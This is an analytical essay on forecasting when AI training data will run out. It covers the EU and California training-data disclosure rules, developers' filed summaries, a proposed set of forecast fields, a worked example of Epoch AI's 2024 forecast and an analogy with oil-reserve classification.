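Forecast dates differ partly because of facts that only developers know, such as how many tokens in a training set are unique and how many are model-generated. The European Union and California now require developers to publish descriptions of their training data. Lawmakers designed these requirements mainly for copyright holders and users, and the descriptions leave out most of what a forecaster needs. The rest of the disagreement comes from forecasters' choices, which they could simply state.

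### What the rules and standards cover

Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market has to publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is free and open-source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives developers three ranges to choose from for text: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Developers count the data after filtering and before training, so extra epochs should not inflate the figure.

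These bands are too wide for forecasting. The middle one spans four orders of magnitude, which is more than ten years of growth at the 2024 rate. The top one has no upper limit, and Llama 3 was already in it in April 2024. A developer's dataset could grow from 15 trillion tokens to the 400 trillion at which Epoch AI expects full utilisation, and the developer would still report the same band.

Developers say whether they generated synthetic data, in which media and with which models, but not how much. They report public datasets separately, even synthetic ones, so a developer who downloads Nvidia's partly synthetic Nemotron-CC lists it with the public datasets.

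The form is more useful on rights. Developers say whether they bought licences, name each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of their public data, and list the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content. A researcher could check those domains' robots.txt files and terms of use, as Longpre and colleagues did, but the result would be rough without token counts for each domain.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish twelve items, listed in the law firm Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). They include the number of data points ("in general ranges"), whether any data are under copyright, whether the developer bought or licensed any, and whether it used synthetic data. According to Crowell's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025), the law requires only a "high-level"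 summary and doesn't define "high-level".

Other schemes are voluntary. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. One is whether a company discloses the size of its training data, and others are whether it discloses its five largest sources of licensed and synthetic data. No indicator covers epochs or the share of training data that is synthetic.

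Dataset builders can also document their data with a datasheet, a questionnaire that Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021). It covers how many items a dataset contains, whether any are redundant, how they were collected and under what licence they are shared. The OSAI Index, which rates the openness of AI models, checks whether each model has a datasheet. Croissant, a format from the industry group MLCommons, makes some of this information machine-readable, including file sizes and licences. Datasheets and Croissant files describe a dataset rather than a training run, so neither has a field for the number of epochs.

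| Rule or standard | Unique tokens | Epochs | Synthetic share | Rights status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU template | One of three bands | No | No, only whether there is any | Partly: licences, large public datasets, top domains |
| AB 2013 | A range of any width | No | No, only whether there is any | Only whether any data are protected, bought or licensed |
| Transparency Index | Total size, if the company gives it | No | No, only the five largest sources | Five largest licensed sources |
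| Datasheets | Number of items and known redundancies | No | Only if the builder mentions it | Licence for the collection |
| Croissant | File sizes | No | No | Licence for the collection |

A forecaster could not work out the number of epochs from any of these. They would also learn little about the documents in a collection from its licence, as FineWeb shows.

### What developers have filed

Developers' obligations in Europe began in August 2025 but had little effect at first. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that OpenAI and Google gave only very brief descriptions in the model cards for GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated three days before enforcement began.

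The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin collects and grades the summaries. It had found 39 by 7 August, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 by early December. AIAL could not find summaries for another 46 models that it thinks need one, but that count depends partly on whether one summary can cover several models. Google (2026) filed a single summary for Gemini 3 Pro and at least seven later models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose summary AIAL lists as missing. A forecaster can't tell from a shared summary whether the dataset grew between one model and the next.

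Three summaries from the summer of 2026 show how much detail varies:

| Model | Text, tokens | Synthetic data | Sources and rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | More than 10 trillion | Yes, from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed models | Names Common Crawl but no crawled sites |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | More than 10 trillion | Yes, from unnamed models | Some licensed data; names Common Crawl but no crawled sites |
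| Apertus 1.5 | 17 trillion | Yes, with no details | Names the main datasets and their licences |

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists crawled domains by category, such as patent repositories and government resources, instead of by name. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) is similar, and adds that part of the data comes from "acquired physical texts". This is consistent with the book scanning described in the *Bartz* case, but the summary doesn't give the amount of data from these texts.

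The Apertus models come from Swiss public institutions. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) identifies the tokenizer used to count the 17 trillion tokens. The developers removed sites that had blocked common AI crawlers by January 2025, even from crawls dating back to 2013. The summary omits the number of epochs and the share of synthetic data, but a researcher could probably work out both because the developers are publishing their datasets and code.

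Most developers that use Common Crawl don't say which crawls they used, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). This omission is serious for a forecaster because "Common Crawl" could mean about 200 billion tokens from one filtered crawl or 20 trillion from the 96 crawls behind FineWeb.

Technical reports are often more informative than legal filings. AIAL gave Microsoft's summary for Phi-4 its lowest grades, a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. Maynard's tracker shows that Microsoft ticked the middle band for its Phi-4 models, although it had published Phi-4's token count and share of synthetic data elsewhere.

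The Californian filings contain even less. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* gives the size of the company's datasets as "trillions of tokens" for text, images, audio and video combined. According to Mondaq, Anthropic and Google also published statements by the deadline, and the law sets no specific penalty for failing to do so.

Companies also score badly in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). They averaged 15% on the five indicators about the properties of training data, and eight of the 13 companies scored zero. Only Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer disclosed a dataset's size, and only IBM named its licensed sources. The average score on all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Some of that fall may have occurred because the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy in 2025.

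A high score on the index doesn't guarantee compliance with the law. IBM scored 95, the highest of any company in the index's three years, but AIAL could not find summaries for IBM's Granite 4.1 and 4.2 models.

### A minimum set of fields

A forecast needs to report about a dozen pieces of information before readers can compare it with another. The next table lists each one with a mistake it would prevent. The sizes of the mistakes come from the evidence in earlier sections and assume that datasets grow by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, unless the table gives another rate.

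| Field | Mistake it prevents | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| **Supply** | | |
| Date of the stock | Comparing a stock for 2024 (300 trillion tokens) with one for 2028 (400 trillion) | 0.3 years |
| Unit, with tokenizer and bytes | Treating a token as a fixed amount of text, when a byte may hold 0.2 to 0.5 tokens | Up to 1.0 year |
| Sources | Treating Common Crawl (130 trillion tokens) as the whole indexed web (510 trillion) | 1.6 years |
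| Deduplication method and scope | Counting a page again each time the crawler visits it | 1.8 years for FineWeb |
| Quality filter and share kept | Comparing a strict filter (7% of English text) with a loose one (46%) | 2.1 years |
| Permission class | Counting text that the developers in question would not use | Up to 4.5 years |
| Machine-written share | Counting the output of models as human writing | 0.3 years if the share is 24% |
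| Repetition allowance | Applying a result from small models to very large ones | 1.4 years |
| **Demand** | | |
| Unique tokens, tokens seen and epochs | Comparing tokens seen with a stock of unique tokens | 0.5 years for 1.5 epochs |
| Synthetic share | Comparing a partly synthetic dataset with a stock of human text | 0.8 years if the share is half |
| Growth rate and its period | Extending an old trend past a slowdown | 6.5 years for a growth rate of 0.14 instead of 0.38 |
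| **Result** | | |
| Event | Reading full utilisation as the date when data become a binding constraint | Perhaps 2.5 years |
| Level of the interval | Comparing an 80% interval with a 90% one | Nearly 2 years of extra width on a six-year range |

The growth rate and the permission class are the most important items to report, followed by the years on which the growth rate is based.

Given any two of unique tokens, epochs and tokens seen, a reader can calculate the third. A developer should still report all three, and preferably the number of passes over each major source, because the average can hide large differences between sources, as it does for the Comma models.

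A forecast should report the scope of deduplication separately from the method, because scope can matter as much as method, as FineWeb's fivefold difference shows. When it gives the share of pages a filter keeps, it should also say whether that is a share of all pages, English pages, pages left after deduplication or some other set.

A forecaster should allow for repeated data on only one side of the comparison between demand and supply. They can compare the unique tokens used in training with the stock of distinct tokens, or the total tokens seen in training with a stock that includes repeats.

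### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast as an example

Villalobos and colleagues provide most of this information in the main text of their paper. The completed form looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date of the stock | 2024 |
| Unit | Tokens from an OpenAI tokenizer, at 4 bytes each (95% interval 2 to 5) |
| Sources | About 250 billion pages in Google's index, with an average of 7,000 bytes of text |
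| Deduplication | **Left open** |
| Filter and share kept | 10 to 40% of deduplicated text, with no single filter specified |
| Permission class | **Left open**; the stock is all public text |
| Machine-written share | **Left open** for the indexed web |
| Repetition allowance | Up to 5 times |
| Unique tokens | About 10 trillion in the largest datasets |
| Tokens seen and epochs | **Left open** for the largest datasets |
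| Synthetic share of training data | **Left open** |
| Growth rate and period | 0.38 orders of magnitude a year (95% interval 0.27 to 0.48), from about 80 models between 2010 and 2024 |
| Event | Full utilisation, with a median of 2028 |
| Interval | 2026 to 2032, with its level **left open** (it is 80%) |

In the completed form, the deduplication and filter entries are inconsistent. The 10 to 40% is a share of deduplicated text, but the count of pages in Google's index includes any copies that Google kept. Removing near copies within each crawl cut FineWeb's text from 36 trillion to 20 trillion tokens. If Google's index contains the same proportion of copies, the estimated effective stock is 1.8 times too large and the forecast date is 0.7 years too late.

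The share of machine-written text is also easy to misread. Villalobos and colleagues base their 2028 date on the indexed web, without deducting AI-generated text. They do exclude it from a separate estimate based on the number of internet users and how much each one writes. Leaving AI-generated text in the indexed web estimate probably made little difference in 2024.

The blank entry for epochs affects demand. Villalobos and colleagues extrapolate dataset sizes in half of their forecast and calculate tokens seen from computation in the other half. They warn in a footnote that these quantities differ. The two are equal only if developers make a single pass over their data, and they say developers typically make between one and four. They compare both halves with a stock that includes repeats, so if developers made four passes, the half based on dataset sizes would give a date 1.6 years too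 late.

The growth rate is complete, and its interval shows how uncertain the date would be even if everyone agreed on the stock. A dataset that grew from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would reach 400 trillion in early 2027 at the interval's highest rate and in mid-2029 at its lowest. Disclosed text datasets have grown by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year since Llama 3, well below the lowest rate.

### Oil reserves as a model

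Oil companies have a similar problem, since there is far more oil underground than anyone can profitably extract. The Society of Petroleum Engineers and other industry bodies maintain a classification that separates the two. Reserves are oil in known fields that a company can extract commercially through a definite project under current conditions. Contingent resources are oil in known fields that a company can't yet extract commercially, perhaps because the price is too low, the technology isn't ready or it lacks a permit. Prospective resources are oil that geologists expect to find. Mining companies likewise distinguish the minerals in the ground from those they can profitably and legally mine.

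Sutskever borrowed the language of oil for his claim about "peak data", but none of the stock estimates discussed so far uses this classification. Applied to the 2024 estimate of the indexed web, with 20% of the text passing a quality filter, it might look like this:

| Oil category | Equivalent for text | Tokens, trillions |
|---|---|---|
| Total in place | All text on the indexed web | 510 |
| Reserves | Good text on sites whose terms don't restrict its use | 45 to 55 |
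| Contingent resources | Good text on sites whose terms do restrict it | 45 to 55 |
| Unrecoverable | Text that quality filters discard | About 410 |
| Prospective resources | Good pages that search engines have not found | Unknown |

This would show why an estimate changed. A court ruling could move text between reserves and contingent resources even if no new text were written. If developers loosened their filters to keep 40% of pages, about 100 trillion tokens would leave the unrecoverable category. Cheaper conversion of PDFs and scanned books would add text that is missing from the table.

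Oil companies also attach probabilities to their reserves. A company has at least a 90% chance of eventually extracting its "proved" reserves or more, and estimates with a 50% and a 10% chance usually accompany them. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the effective stock is 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens. If the uncertainty is lognormal (symmetrical when measured in orders of magnitude), the stock has a 90% chance of being at least 130 trillion tokens, a 50% chance of being at least 320 trillion and a 10% chance of being at least 780 trillion. The low figure gives a forecast date two years earlier than the high one.

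The comparison with oil fails in one basic respect, because burning oil uses it up and training on text does not. Even after full utilisation of the stock, a developer can use the same text for its next model, and so can every competitor. Oil production in a field eventually peaks because the remaining oil gets harder to extract, but nothing similar forces the use of text to decline.

Because text can be copied, developers' holdings also can't be added together the way oil companies' reserves can. Two developers with 10 trillion tokens each may have nearly the same 10 trillion. Reserves of text also differ by developer, because many more sites block OpenAI than Meta. A useful classification for data would therefore state whose access it describes and would never subtract text that has already been used.

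### Objections from developers

Developers' main objection is that the details of their data are trade secrets. Goodwin calls the way a company chooses and processes training data its "secret recipe", which competitors could use to copy its methods. xAI sued California over AB 2013, arguing that forced disclosure takes its property in violation of the US Constitution. The European Commission accepted a milder version of this argument when it chose its three "very broad" bands and decided not to require the exact mix of sources.

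Narrower bands would give forecasters most of what they need without revealing the mix. If each band were twice as wide as the last (10 to 20 trillion tokens, 20 to 40, 40 to 80 and so on), a forecaster who assumed the band's logarithmic midpoint would misplace the date by at most 0.4 years. Llama 3, Qwen3 and Inkling would fall into three different bands, whereas the EU template puts them all in the top one. Meta, Alibaba and Thinking Machines Lab have published the exact totals for these models, which suggests that a total alone reveals little. The synthetic share is more sensitive because it offers clues to a developer's methods, but Microsoft and Arcee have published theirs.

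Legal risk is a better reason for developers not to disclose details of their training data. Wan and colleagues note that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from being open about it. In December 2025, an OpenAI lawyer urged California lawmakers not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in a training set, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). But this objection applies to lists of sources and works, not to total tokens, epochs or the synthetic share, which don't identify individual works. Researchers can also estimate how much of the web is in each permission class without developers' help, by auditing websites as Longpre and colleagues did.

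Developers could also report confidential figures to an auditor. The EU's AI Office can already check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly and demand corrections. An auditor with access to the data could count unique tokens in every large dataset with the same tokenizer and deduplication method, which would make the figures more comparable than developers' own. For a forecast of full utilisation, the auditor would only need to publish the size of the largest dataset each year, without the developer's name. Competitors might still guess whose it was, because so few companies can train the largest models.

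Some fields take more work to report than others. Developers need to know how many tokens they train on to plan a run, so reporting tokens seen takes almost no extra work. Counting unique tokens across an entire dataset is harder, especially if the developer has removed copies only within separate parts. Estimating the machine-written share would be manageable if developers tested only a sample. Small developers could reasonably give rougher figures, just as the Commission lets them list fewer domains.

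A long form also risks making weak estimates look exact. Two such estimates are the machine-written share, on which detectors disagree, and the repetition allowance, which nobody has measured for a trillion-parameter model. Forecasters can limit this risk by entering ranges and writing "unknown" where they have no evidence. Other forecasters can then try different values for the unknowns and see how far the date moves.
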